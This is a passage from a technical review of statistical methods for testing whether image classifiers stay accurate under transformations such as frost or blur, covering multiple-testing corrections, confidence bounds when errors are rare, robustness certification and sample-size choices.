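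With a margin of 5 points, no error on the test set and an overestimate of 2 points on the user's data, the filter should allow an estimated drop of only 3 points. (Anyone implementing this should calculate the overestimate as estimated minus true accuracy. The paper's formal definition of the calibration error has the opposite sign from the lemma that uses it.)

The main experiments used a margin of zero and no adjustment. The largest set used satellite photographs in 62 categories of building and land use, grouped by year and region. True accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's data in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 comparisons, and the filter returned "suitable" in none of them. It missed some gains of up to 3 points, but accepted more than 80% of the cases with larger gains and all of those with gains above 6 points. As in the 2022 rule, a margin of zero means that a classifier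 can fail to get a favourable verdict even if it has not become worse.

Among the groups of satellite photographs where accuracy had truly dropped, the filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 2.7% of cases for the same years as the training data and 1.8% for later years. Both rates are below the intended 5%, but they are averages that include many large, easily detected drops. The mistakes cluster around a difference of zero, so the rate for a very small drop could be higher. The 29,000 comparisons also reuse 46 groups of photographs and three trained networks, so they are much less informative than 29,000 independent trials.

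A poor choice of signals can make the test unreliable. When Pouget and colleagues used only the standard deviation of the classifier's raw scores, the filter approved 81% of the later groups on which accuracy had dropped, despite a nominal error rate of 5%. The statistical test was unchanged, but its input no longer tracked accuracy. The researchers also caution that the filter tests average accuracy and does not address safety-critical uses in which each failure counts. An operator could use it to decide when to collect labels, but on its own it is weak evidence that a classifier meets a safety requirement.

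### Several transformations and several classifiers

A full check of a classifier covers eight transformations and two requirements, and each test has a 5% chance of a wrong pass. Whether the tester needs to correct for running multiple tests depends on how they combine the results into a decision.

If the classifier must pass every test, no correction for multiple tests is needed. Suppose its true loss exceeds the margin for frost but not for any other transformation. It can pass overall only if it wrongly passes the frost test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well can only lower the chance of a wrong overall pass. For the same reason, both tests in an equivalence test can use the full 5% level.

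Requiring a classifier to pass every test makes good classifiers fail more often. If a classifier has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.8⁸, or 17%. To raise that overall chance to 80%, it needs about a 97% chance of passing each one, so its true loss must be 3.56 standard errors below the margin instead of 2.49. Tests that use the same photographs tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of passing them all drops somewhat less.

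The opposite case is when a team needs only one success. Suppose it tests 13 classifiers on frost and plans to use one that passes. If all 13 have a true loss exactly at the margin and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong pass by the number of tests. Each classifier then has to pass at the 0.38% level, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.67. For the 2,000 images, the paired bound rises from 0.018 to 0.023, so the classifier no longer passes at a margin of 0.02. The team could also pick the best of the 13 and test it once more on new photographs with the ordinary bound.

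Hu and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing when they tested 13 classifiers. This does not undermine their conclusion, because repeated testing produces false passes and none of their classifiers passed. Their results cover 104 combinations of classifier, transformation and requirement. About five of these would have passed by chance if every true loss had been exactly zero and the errors had been correct standard errors.

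Reporting a separate verdict for each transformation also requires a correction for multiple tests if readers will act on any single verdict. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used Holm's method for their nine comparisons. It ranks the p-values (smaller ones are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis), compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Their main claim, that the interpretable model was non-inferior to every competitor, would have been valid without the correction because it required all nine tests to succeed. Testing one difference against several margins also needs no correction, as Knopov and Shvai point out, since any result that fits within 0.01 also fits within 0.02.

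Repeated testing over time is harder to notice. A team raises its risk of a false pass if it adds photographs after each failed test and stops at the first pass, or if it reruns the program with new seeds until the bound drops below the margin. For data that arrive in stages, Pouget and colleagues suggest group-sequential methods, which set a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need, so that the total risk stays at 5%. The thresholds should come from established statistical software, because the paper's appendix formula for one of these methods, O'Brien–Fleming, allows a 5% risk at the last look alone, which brings the total across all looks above 5%.

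## How bounds behave when almost every prediction is right or unchanged

Adding 1.645 standard errors to an estimate gives a reliable bound only if estimates from repeated test sets are roughly normally distributed. They are in the example with 2,000 images, because the accuracy loss is calculated from 100 discordant pairs. But a good classifier may change only one or two predictions, or none, under a mild transformation. The normal formula and the ordinary bootstrap then tend to make the bound too low, so a classifier can pass the test with very little evidence.

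### A test set without a single error

Suppose a classifier correctly labels five easy photographs and one frosted version of each. The accuracy loss is zero, and its standard error is also zero because all five pairs give the same result. The bound is 0 + 1.645 × 0 = 0, so the classifier passes the 2022 rule. Resampling gives the same bound, because every batch drawn from these five pairs also has zero loss.

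If the classifier changes its label on a share p of all pairs in the population, the chance that N independent pairs contain no change is (1 − p)^N. For p = 45% and N = 5, this is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, so about one such test in 20 would find no changes even though the classifier changes nearly half of its labels in the population.

An exact upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

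p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

When no prediction changes, the bound is 45% for five pairs and about 1% for 300. For larger samples, 3/N is a good approximation. The bound never reaches zero, so a tester who uses it needs a margin above zero.

### When the sample contains only a few changes

Suppose the true share of changed predictions is 1% and the tester has 300 pairs. Samples of this size contain three changes on average, but about 20% of them contain one or none. With no change, the normal formula gives an upper bound of 0%, and with one change it gives 0.88%. Both are below the true 1%, so the bound is too low in about 20% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

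The formula does badly because it calculates the standard error from the same count as the estimate. A sample that happens to contain too few changes gives a low estimate and a small standard error, and both errors make the upper bound too low. The distribution of the count is also skewed, since the count cannot go below zero but has a long tail above the average.

The percentile bootstrap has a similar weakness. Its one-sided 95% bound is the 95th percentile of the resampled scores. If one label in 300 changed, resampling simulates how many changes would occur if the true rate were one in 300, which gives a bound of three in 300, or 1.0%. A proper bound is instead the highest true rate at which a sample with so few changes would still be reasonably likely.

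The expected number of changes matters more here than the number of images. Twenty images with an error rate of 5% and 1,000 images with a rate of 0.1% both have one expected error and about a 36% chance of containing none. Hu and colleagues reported that Gaussian noise changed 0.51% of ResNet50's predicted labels. At that rate, 77% of batches of 50 contain no change, while a sample of 10,000 pairs contains about 51, enough for the normal formula to work well.

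### Four alternatives

In the formulas below, x is the number of changed predictions among N pairs, p̂ is x/N, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the zero-error calculation to any count. It is the rate p at which the chance of x or fewer changes is exactly 5%:

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of N. Statistical software gives the answer directly as the 95% quantile of a Beta(x + 1, N − x) distribution. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses this form to bound the error rate of an image classifier, and sets the bound to 100% when there are no data. Coverage is at least 95% for every sample size and every true rate. The bound is often slightly higher than necessary, because a count can only take whole values. It is the best choice for a formal verdict on a simple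 proportion.

The Wilson bound keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at the candidate rate instead of the observed one:

(p̂ + z²/2N + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N).

The Wilson upper bound needs no special software and stays above zero when x is zero. The Agresti–Coull bound simplifies it by adding z²/2 changed and z²/2 unchanged pairs to the data and then applying the normal formula.

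The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, works for scores that are not simple proportions, such as agreement loss. It replaces the 95th percentile of the resampled scores with the percentile

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))).

In the BCa formula, z₀ depends on the share of resampled scores at or below the original estimate, and a measures skewness using scores recalculated with one image left out at a time. If no prediction changed, z₀ is infinite and a is zero divided by zero, so the BCa bound is undefined. With one change in 300, the formula uses roughly the 99.999th percentile, which 9,999 resamples are too few to estimate. A program that counts only half of the tied scores when it calculates z₀ would use the 99.6th percentile instead. BCa is therefore a poor choice when changes are very rare.

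Anglin proposes a simpler fix, the bootstrap with pseudo-counts. The tester adds two made-up pairs, one changed and one unchanged, then resamples N + 2 pairs and takes the percentile as usual. For F1, the tester adds one case to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label. Anglin tested the method on proportions and F1, but not on a difference such as accuracy loss.

These are the one-sided upper 95% bounds on the share of changed predictions in three samples:

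| Method | 0 changed of 300 | 1 changed of 300 | 120 changed of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0% | 0.88% | 6.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% | 1.00% | 6.9% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 1.48% | 6.9% |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 0.99% | 1.66% | 6.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.99% | 1.57% | 6.9% |

With 120 changes, the choice of method makes almost no difference.

### Coverage in two simulation studies

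Two studies from 2026 measured how often such intervals contain the true value. Both tested two-sided 95% intervals.

Anglin simulated independent cases with true success rates from 50% to 95% and sample sizes from 10 to 250, using 2,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. With a true rate of 95% and 20 cases, the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap each contained the true rate only 66% of the time. With 10 cases, the normal interval contained it 40% of the time and the percentile bootstrap 38%. Nearly all the intervals that missed the true rate came from samples without an error. At a true rate of 95%, 60% of samples of 10 contain no error, and both methods then return an interval containing only the value 100%.

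The other methods did much better:

- Clopper–Pearson coverage was essentially always at least 95%.
- Agresti–Coull never fell below 92.5%.
- Wilson was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, with a low of 89% at 11 cases and a true rate of 95%.
- BCa was unreliable below about 50 cases at a true rate of 90%, and below about 75 at 95%.
- The bootstrap with one pseudo-success and one pseudo-failure was acceptable at every size and rate tested. Adding two of each sometimes lowered coverage to 25% in samples under 50.

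André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, started from real classifiers instead of chosen success rates. They took 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the truth. They drew 10,000 samples at each size from 10 to 250 and calculated intervals by several methods. For accuracy with 10 images, median coverage was about 95% for Wilson, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. From about 25 images, the differences were too small to matter. Clopper–Pearson intervals covered the true accuracy more often than necessary.

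The percentile bootstrap did far better in this study than in Anglin's (91% against 38% for samples of 10), probably because many of the medical classifiers made more errors, so fewer samples had none. Hu and colleagues list original accuracies that are all above 99%, so Anglin's results at 95% are the closer guide. The advice that methods converge at about 25 images would be badly wrong for such classifiers, since they would usually make no errors on 25 images.

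### From two-sided intervals to one-sided bounds

Two-sided coverage of 95% could mean that 2.5% of intervals miss the true value on each side, or that all 5% miss it on the side that makes the classifier look too good.

Of the two studies, only Anglin provides direct evidence of the direction in which intervals miss. When the percentile bootstrap missed, the whole interval usually lay above the true success rate, so the classifier looked better than it was. For a tester counting changed predictions, the equivalent error is an upper bound that is too low. The failure at zero errors affects one-sided bounds just as much. With 20 images and a true error rate of 5%, the one-sided normal bound is 0% in 36% of samples, so its coverage is about 64%.

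Good two-sided coverage does not reliably carry over to one-sided bounds. With 300 pairs and no change, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89%. If the true rate is just above that, nearly 7% of samples will contain no change and give a bound that is too low. This is slightly more than the intended 5%, and Clopper–Pearson avoids the excess. Anglin found that adding two pseudo-successes and two pseudo-failures produced intervals whose misses often made the classifier look worse than it was. A safety test can tolerate that error, although it will fail some good classifiers.

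### Rare errors in repeated versions of a photograph

None of these bounds is valid if the tester treats several frosted versions of one photograph as independent pairs. Anglin measured the effect of a similar mistake on simulated texts grouped by writer. With 5 to 50 writers, about 30 texts each and a true success rate of 90%, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval, which assumes the texts are independent, covered the true rate only about 65% of the time.

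One repair is to replace the number of texts, or of image pairs, with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)),

where B is the number of versions per photograph and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between photographs. In the earlier example with five versions each of 2,000 photographs, ρ is 0.4, which gives the same 3,846 independent pairs as before. The tester can use n_eff in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. Clopper–Pearson also accepts it, but the result is then an approximation and loses its guarantee.

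With few groups, the tester should also multiply n_eff by (z/t)², where t is the Student's t value corresponding to z, to allow for a poorly estimated variance. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people, this raised Agresti–Coull coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%. With pseudo-counts, which add one invented person with one success and one failure, coverage was 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap and 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. For images, the equivalent would be an invented photograph with one changed and one unchanged version.

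### A cap on accuracy loss without labels

Accuracy loss cannot exceed the share of changed predictions, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the loss. In the example, 120 of 2,000 predictions (6%) changed, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 6.9%. Without labelling any images, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that population accuracy falls by at most about 6.9 percentage points.

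The agreement loss, s₀ − sₜ, also cannot exceed the share of changed predictions, 1 − sₜ, because agreement on the least-changed pairs, s₀, is at most 100%.

The cap is much looser than the paired bound of 1.8 points because it counts every change as a loss, including the 40 corrections and the 20 moves between wrong labels. With 2,000 pairs, the cap falls below a margin of 2 points only if at most 29 predictions change. It is therefore most useful for very stable classifiers. If none of the predictions changes, the cap is about 1 point with only 300 pairs.

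When the cap is too high, the tester needs to label only the 120 images whose prediction changed. An image whose prediction stays the same after the transformation adds nothing to the accuracy loss, whether that prediction is right or wrong. Labelling the 120 images reveals the 60 losses and 40 gains, which give the estimated loss of 1.0 point and the paired bound of 1.8 points.

These labels also allow an exact bound on the loss, which is useful when discordant pairs are too rare for the normal formula. The tester calculates an upper 97.5% Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of losses and subtracts a lower 97.5% bound on the share of gains. Each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 5% of the time. In the example, the result is 3.8 − 1.4 = 2.4 points. This is higher than 1.8 because it combines two unfavourable cases that rarely occur together. For the five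 easy photographs, the same calculation gives 52 points, so they no longer produce a pass.

A tester might also try several upper limits on visual change and report the widest range in which the cap stays below the margin. Each limit is a separate test. Gogulapati faced this problem when choosing which predictions of a CIFAR-10 classifier to accept and which to refer to a person, so he fixed 315 candidate rules in advance and applied the Bonferroni correction. With no errors in the sample, the correction raises the bound from about 3/N to about 8.7/N. With 1,000 labelled images and a target error rate of 5%, a rule based on the spread of the class probabilities still accepted 85% of the test images, of which 2.05% were wrong. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scoring methods had no rule that met the target.

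### Scores that are not yes or no

Clopper–Pearson requires outcomes with two values, such as changed or unchanged. If a tester averages the change in correctness over several versions of each photograph, the result can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Concentration inequalities give a guaranteed bound for any such score, provided that its limits are known and the photographs are independent. The best known, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the one-sided bound

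estimate + (u − l) √(ln(1/0.05) / 2N),

where l and u are the lowest and highest possible values. (In the general formula that André and colleagues print, the range is inside the square root without being squared. This makes no difference for scores from 0 to 1, but it does for scores from −1 to 1.)

Hoeffding's formula ignores how much the scores vary, which makes its bound loose. For 300 pairs with no changed prediction, the bound is 7.1%, against about 1% for Clopper–Pearson. For the accuracy loss on 2,000 images, it is 6.5 points instead of 1.8. In tests on programs that outline organs and tumours in medical scans, André and colleagues found that Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as ordinary ones. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance, gave narrower intervals than Hoeffding from about 200 cases, but they were still more than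 twice as wide as ordinary ones at 2,000.

### Guarantees from other kinds of test

Some researchers bound the effect of changes to an image without using the bootstrap. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) runs an exact binomial test on each image. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) draws one large sample to certify a classifier over a distribution of images. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues) certifies individual predictions for every setting of a transformation.

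| Method | What it guarantees | Over what | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Lim | A minimum accuracy under random perturbations | The test distribution, by way of a test on each image | From about 20 to several thousand copies of each image |
| Blohm and colleagues | Confident predictions rarely change within a given distance | The data distribution, for all distances and most confidence levels at once | 31,635 or 989,534 images, with a search around each |
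| Korzh and colleagues | The predicted label does not change | One image, for all parameter values in a range | 1,000 transformed copies of each image |

Mu and Lim consider perturbations that alter each pixel by a small amount, not blur or frost. For each image, they draw random perturbations and test whether the share of wrong predictions is at most κ. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true share were κ. If q is the share of images that pass and α is the error rate of each test, their lower bound on average accuracy under perturbation is

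(1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α).

With the paper's default values of 0.1 for both κ and α, the bound cannot exceed 73.6% even if every image passes. The maximum is this low partly because of a sign error in the derivation. Correcting the denominator to 1 − α raises it to 90%. On CIFAR-10, the best of the six training methods reached a lower bound of just over 90.6%, which is possible only with smaller values of κ and α. Smaller values require more perturbed copies of each image. An image without any errors needs 22 copies to pass at the default settings and 459 when κ and α are both 0.01. If the true error share is half of κ, the paper's sample-size formula gives about 180 and 6,300 copies for the same two settings.

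The bound also treats q as known, although q is estimated from a finite test set. A Clopper–Pearson lower bound on q would fix this. A tester who only wants average accuracy under random perturbation can perturb each test image once and apply Clopper–Pearson to the results, which takes much less computation. If 9,500 of 10,000 perturbed images are classified correctly, average accuracy is at least 94.6% with 95% confidence. The separate tests are worth the extra computation when the tester needs to know which images are fragile.

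For each sampled image, Blohm and colleagues record the classifier's confidence and use a search program to find the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction. If no sampled image with confidence of at least κ (here a confidence level) changes prediction within distance ρ, the share of all such images that do so is below ε/p_min, where p_min is the minimum share of images that must reach that confidence. This limit was 5% with 31,635 images and 1% with 989,534. Both limits hold with 99% probability for every distance at once, and for every confidence level that enough sampled images reach. For one distance and one confidence level fixed in advance, about 1,840 images without a counterexample would give the same ε as the smaller sample, so being able to choose them afterwards requires about 17 times as many images.

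The number of images required does not grow with the size of the image or the network, but the images must be independent. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so Blohm and colleagues added random noise to existing ones to get enough. The noisy copies are repeated versions of the same photographs, so they have the problem described above. Of 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee on separate test images, and most of the violations on one of the networks came from a single split of the data. Their formula also allows for a mismatch between the sampled and real distributions, but at the stricter settings a difference of half a percentage point in total probability raises the limit above 100%, where it guarantees nothing.

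The search program also matters. The larger runs used an attack that looks for a nearby image with a different label but can miss a closer one. The runs with 31,635 images used a verification tool that gives a proven minimum distance. The theory holds for any search method, so a tester could in principle use one that finds the smallest visual change at which frost alters the label.

Korzh and colleagues give the strongest guarantee for an individual image, but it applies to a smoothed classifier, which averages the original network's predictions over many random transformations of the image. A small further change in brightness or blur barely alters that average, so a label with a large enough majority is guaranteed to stay the same throughout a range of settings. For a brightness shift with normally distributed smoothing, the certified shift is the smoothing's standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(h),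 where h is a lower bound on the majority's share.

They estimate h from 1,000 transformed copies with a Clopper–Pearson bound at a level of 0.001. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on h is about 99.2%, so zero observed errors cannot be treated as proof of a zero error rate. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the smoothed network was correct and certified for 69% under brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, with a lower 95% bound of about 65%. It was correct and certified for 59% under blur and for 20% when four transformations acted together. Certifying the 500 photographs took between about 1,350 and 2,900 seconds in the cases they timed.

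The method covers transformations such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, where applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Rotation does not qualify, because each turn requires estimating new pixel values. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) bounds that additional error and certifies 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Frost and JPEG compression do not combine this way either, so for those two a tester still has to rely on sampling and a bound on the average.

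## How to judge whether the sample is large enough

A bootstrap test relies on two samples. The first is the set of collected photographs, and the second is the set of batches a program draws from them, with randomly chosen transformation settings. Either sample can be too small, and checking that one is large enough doesn't show whether the other is.

Hu and colleagues check only whether the program makes enough random draws. They consider it hard to give minimum values for n, the number of batches, and k, the number of images per batch, so they run the program twice with different seeds (the numbers that fix its random draws). If the two runs give similar estimates, they treat n as large enough. They don't specify how close the estimates must be.

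### The claim that the bootstrap always converges

To justify this check, they write that the bootstrap "always converges with enough batches of samples for normal distributions". The source they cite, Athreya's *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (1987), is about a case where the bootstrap can fail. It studies averages of quantities with infinite variance, such as insurance losses under some models, where a single extreme value can dominate the total. Normally, as the sample grows, the distribution of the resampled averages settles into the shape that averages from new samples would have. Athreya proved that with infinite variance it never settles, because its shape still depends on which extreme values the sample happened to include. Knight gave a second proof in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (1989), and *Necessary Conditions for the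 Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) shows that even a mild form of the method needs finite variance to work reliably.

Image tests don't have this problem because their outcomes are bounded. A prediction is either right (1) or wrong (0). If it is right with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The change in correctness for one image is −1, 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1. Hu and colleagues cite the wrong paper, but the bootstrap works for their scores when the test set is large enough.

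A second problem with the claim is that "converges" can refer to two different limits. With more batches, the mean over the batches approaches a value fixed by the photographs in the test set, whereas with more photographs, the estimate approaches the true value for the population they came from. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (2026) makes the same distinction for bootstrap intervals, where extra resamples improve the numerical approximation but not the statistical one.

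Agreement between seeds is evidence only of the first kind of convergence, which occurs with any test set because a finite list of numbers always has a finite variance. With enough resamples, two seeds would agree even on data like Athreya's, where the bootstrap gives the wrong answer.

### What two seeds measure

In the example with 2,000 images, the accuracy loss is 0.010 and its paired standard error is 0.0050. One run of 200 batches of 50 has a Monte Carlo error, the error due only to the program's random draws, of 0.0022. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.003.

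The table compares this test set with a 20-image test set in which the classifier labels one image correctly before the transformation and incorrectly after it. Each image has one fixed transformed version.

| Images in the test set | Batches of 50 | Typical difference between two seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0032 | 0.0050 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.0031 | 0.049 |
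| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0003 | 0.049 |

The seeds agree equally well for both test sets, although the estimate from 20 images is about ten times less certain. If none of the 20 images were discordant, every batch would have a loss of zero, and any two seeds would agree exactly after one batch. When 5% of pairs in the population are discordant, 36% of 20-image test sets contain no discordant pairs.

Agreement between seeds doesn't justify the choice of k either. The 2022 pass rule uses the batch spread as its error, and that spread depends on k. But two long runs with the same k will give nearly the same spread, whatever k is.

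The check does detect a run that is much too short. The sample command in *Requirement checking method* uses two batches of ten images. At that size, the Monte Carlo error in the example would be 5 percentage points, and runs with different seeds would typically differ by 7 points.

A second run with a new seed can also reveal that a program has tried too few transformation settings. Suppose, as before, that 0.03 of the variance of 0.05 comes from differences between settings on the same photograph. If the program gives each photograph one random amount of frost and keeps it throughout a run, the losses from two seeds typically differ by √(2 × 0.03 / 2,000) = 0.0055, however many batches the program draws. With five settings per photograph, the typical difference falls to 0.0024. The new seed has to change the settings as well as the batches, so reusing saved frosted images in the second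 run would hide the problem.

### A tolerance in place of "similar"

A tester can replace "similar" with a calculation. Let σ_b be the batch spread of the loss and η the largest acceptable difference between the mean over n batches and the value that infinitely many batches would give. The Monte Carlo error is σ_b/√n, so the mean is within η of that value in 95% of runs if

n ≥ (1.96 σ_b / η)².

In the example, σ_b is 0.0316, so a tolerance of 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) requires n = (1.96 × 0.0316 / 0.001)², or about 3,800 batches. To keep two runs within 0.001 of each other 95% of the time, each run needs twice as many batches. This calculation matters only when the program picks new transformation settings for every draw, because the loss can be estimated without resampling when the transformed images are fixed.

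The tolerance should depend on how close the result is to the margin. In the example, the paired upper bound is 0.0182, which is 0.0018 below the margin of 0.02. With 200 batches, the Monte Carlo error is 0.0022, which is larger than this gap. Even if the program uses the correct standard error, about 21% of runs would fail the classifier, so two runs with different seeds would have opposite results about a third of the time. Reducing the share of failing runs to 1% takes about 1,700 batches.

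### Why one pair of seeds is weak evidence

Two imprecise runs can easily agree by chance. With 200 batches of 50, about a quarter of all pairs of runs would differ by less than 0.001, even though 200 batches are far too few for a tolerance of 0.001. With the sample command's two batches of ten, about 30% of pairs would give exactly the same loss, because so few draws can produce only a handful of different values.

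A single difference is also a poor estimate of the Monte Carlo error. Dividing it by √2 gives an estimate, but the 95% interval for the true error runs from 0.45 to 32 times that estimate. Knopov and Shvai had the same problem with training runs. They estimated the variance from two runs of each method, so the number of runs needed to show equivalence could have been anywhere from 4 to several thousand.

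One run of 200 batches gives 200 separate values of the loss. These are enough to estimate the spread between batches to within about 11%, and dividing that spread by √200 gives the Monte Carlo error. This is much better evidence than a second seed, and it takes no extra computation. A second run is still worthwhile as a check on the software. For example, if the two results match to the last digit, the program may have ignored the new seed.

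*Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding* (2026), a study of how passengers in Tokyo choose trains, also uses seeds as a secondary check. It first calculates the Monte Carlo error of its bootstrap standard errors, then repeats the bootstrap with other seeds. One standard error changed by about 10% in one comparison of simulation settings. The researchers accepted this because the standard error was small enough compared with the estimate that the change did not affect their conclusions.

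### Choosing the number of resamples

Statisticians have more formal rules for this choice. Andrews and Buchinsky (2000), in *A Three-Step Method for Choosing the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions*, measure accuracy as the percentage deviation from an ideal bootstrap with infinitely many resamples. Poi (2004), in *From the help desk*, explains their method for standard errors. To be within P per cent of the ideal value with a chosen probability, the number of resamples B must be about

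B = 10,000 z² ω / P², with ω = (2 + γ)/4.

Here z is the normal multiplier for that probability, such as 1.96 for 95%. The excess kurtosis γ measures how much heavier the tails of the resampled scores are than those of a normal distribution. The tester starts with γ = 0, runs that many resamples, estimates γ from them and adds more if the formula now requires it. (Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance. The formula as printed in Poi's article divides by the square root of the variance instead.)

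In Poi's example, a regression on car data, a 5% tolerance with 99% probability initially requires 1,326 resamples. Slightly heavy tails raise the number to 1,454. Even then, one of the standard errors has a 19.7% chance of being more than 2.5% from its ideal value.

The formula also applies to the batch spread of an image test. For a 5% tolerance with 95% probability, it gives about 770 batches if γ is zero. In the example, batches of 50 contain only two or three discordant pairs on average, so γ is about 0.34 and about 900 batches are needed. Poi stresses that the method compares the result only with what an infinite number of resamples would give, not with the true value. He adds that the choice of B does not matter if the bootstrap is inconsistent.

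*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) reports that a similar number of resamples, 500 to 1,000, kept the relative error of standard errors below 5% on a platform for online experiments. Running time is proportional to the number of resamples, and the error is inversely proportional to its square root, so halving the error takes four times as long. Fewer resamples can be enough for some quantities. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) recommends starting with 50 bootstrap datasets, estimating the Monte Carlo error and adding more datasets if the error is too large.

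For a pass-or-fail test, what matters most is whether more resampling would change the verdict. Davidson and MacKinnon, in *Bootstrap Tests*, point out that a bootstrap test's outcome depends on both the data and the simulation, and that it should depend only on the data. Fixing the seed would remove the second dependence only if everybody used the same random number generator with the same seed. They propose this procedure for a test at the 5% level:

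1. Draw 99 resamples and estimate the p-value.
2. Check whether the estimate is clearly above or below 0.05, allowing for its Monte Carlo error at a strict level such as 0.001.
3. If it is clear, stop. Otherwise, roughly double the number of resamples and check again, up to a maximum of 12,799.

They tested the procedure on two million simulated datasets. In one setting, where the ideal test rejected the null hypothesis about 75% of the time, the procedure used 1,974 resamples on average and disagreed with the ideal test in 0.85% of cases. A test with a fixed 1,999 resamples disagreed in 2.1%. The procedure does better because it stops early on clear cases and uses more resamples on close ones. For testers who prefer a fixed number, Davidson and MacKinnon's simulations suggest at least 399 resamples for a test at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level, to keep the loss of power to about one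 percentage point.

The same idea works for a confidence bound. A tester can begin with 200 batches and keep doubling until the bound is at least three Monte Carlo errors away from the margin. The example would usually need between 1,600 and 6,400 batches. Unlike drawing batches until the classifier passes, this rule does not favour a pass, because a clear failure also ends the run. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) avoided this bias by using a pilot study to fix the number of simulated datasets in advance and keeping to that number after the main results were known.

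### How many images to collect

The number of images needs a separate calculation, based on the margin δ and the share of discordant pairs ψ. If the true accuracy loss is zero, the variance per image equals ψ and the standard error for N images is √(ψ/N). An 80% chance of passing, known as 80% power, again takes a distance of 2.487 standard errors, here between the true loss of zero and the margin. Setting δ = 2.487 √(ψ/N) and solving for N gives

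N ≈ 6.2 ψ / δ².

| Share of discordant pairs (ψ) | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 5% | 770 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 6,200 | 24,700 |

The smallest number in the table, 310 images, is the least reliable because a sample of that size would contain only about six discordant pairs, and the normal approximation is poor for so few. A true loss Δ above zero increases the number of images needed, because (δ − Δ)² replaces δ². With a margin of 2 points and a true loss of 1 point, a tester needs about 3,100 images, as many as for a margin of 1 point and no loss.

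A tester has to estimate ψ before collecting the test set. One way, which needs no labels, is to measure the share of predictions that change. This share is an upper limit on ψ because every discordant pair is also a changed prediction. In the example, 6% of predictions change, which gives a sample size of about 930 images for a 2-point margin.

The other way to estimate ψ is to label a small pilot set, but the estimate can be too low by chance. Knopov and Shvai measured how such underestimates affect a similar formula for training runs. They estimated the variance from five runs per method and aimed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, but achieved only 66% at one margin and 60% at another. Replacing the estimated variance with its upper 80% confidence bound raised these figures to 80% and 78%. If an image test has 10 discordant pairs in a pilot of 200, the estimate of ψ is 5%, but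 the upper 80% bound is about 6.8%. Using the bound raises the number of images needed for a 2-point margin from 770 to about 1,050.

N is the number of independent photographs. With the variances assumed earlier, 0.02 between photographs and 0.03 between settings, making five transformed versions of each photograph instead of one reduces the required N from 770 to about 400. Even with unlimited versions, about 310 photographs would be needed.

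Testing agreement requires many more images than testing accuracy because the agreement baseline uses only the least-changed 5% of pairs. If the share of predictions that agree, s, is the same at every level of visual change, the test needs roughly 117 s(1 − s)/δ² pairs, where δ is the margin. At 98% agreement and a 2-point margin, that is about 5,700 pairs. An accuracy test with the same 2% of changed predictions would need at most 310, but its images would need labels.

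Shen and colleagues' coverage rule requires at least 20 images in each interval of visual change, but this does not guarantee a precise estimate in any of them. At 90% accuracy, an estimate from 20 images has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Their fitted curve partly compensates by combining information from neighbouring intervals.

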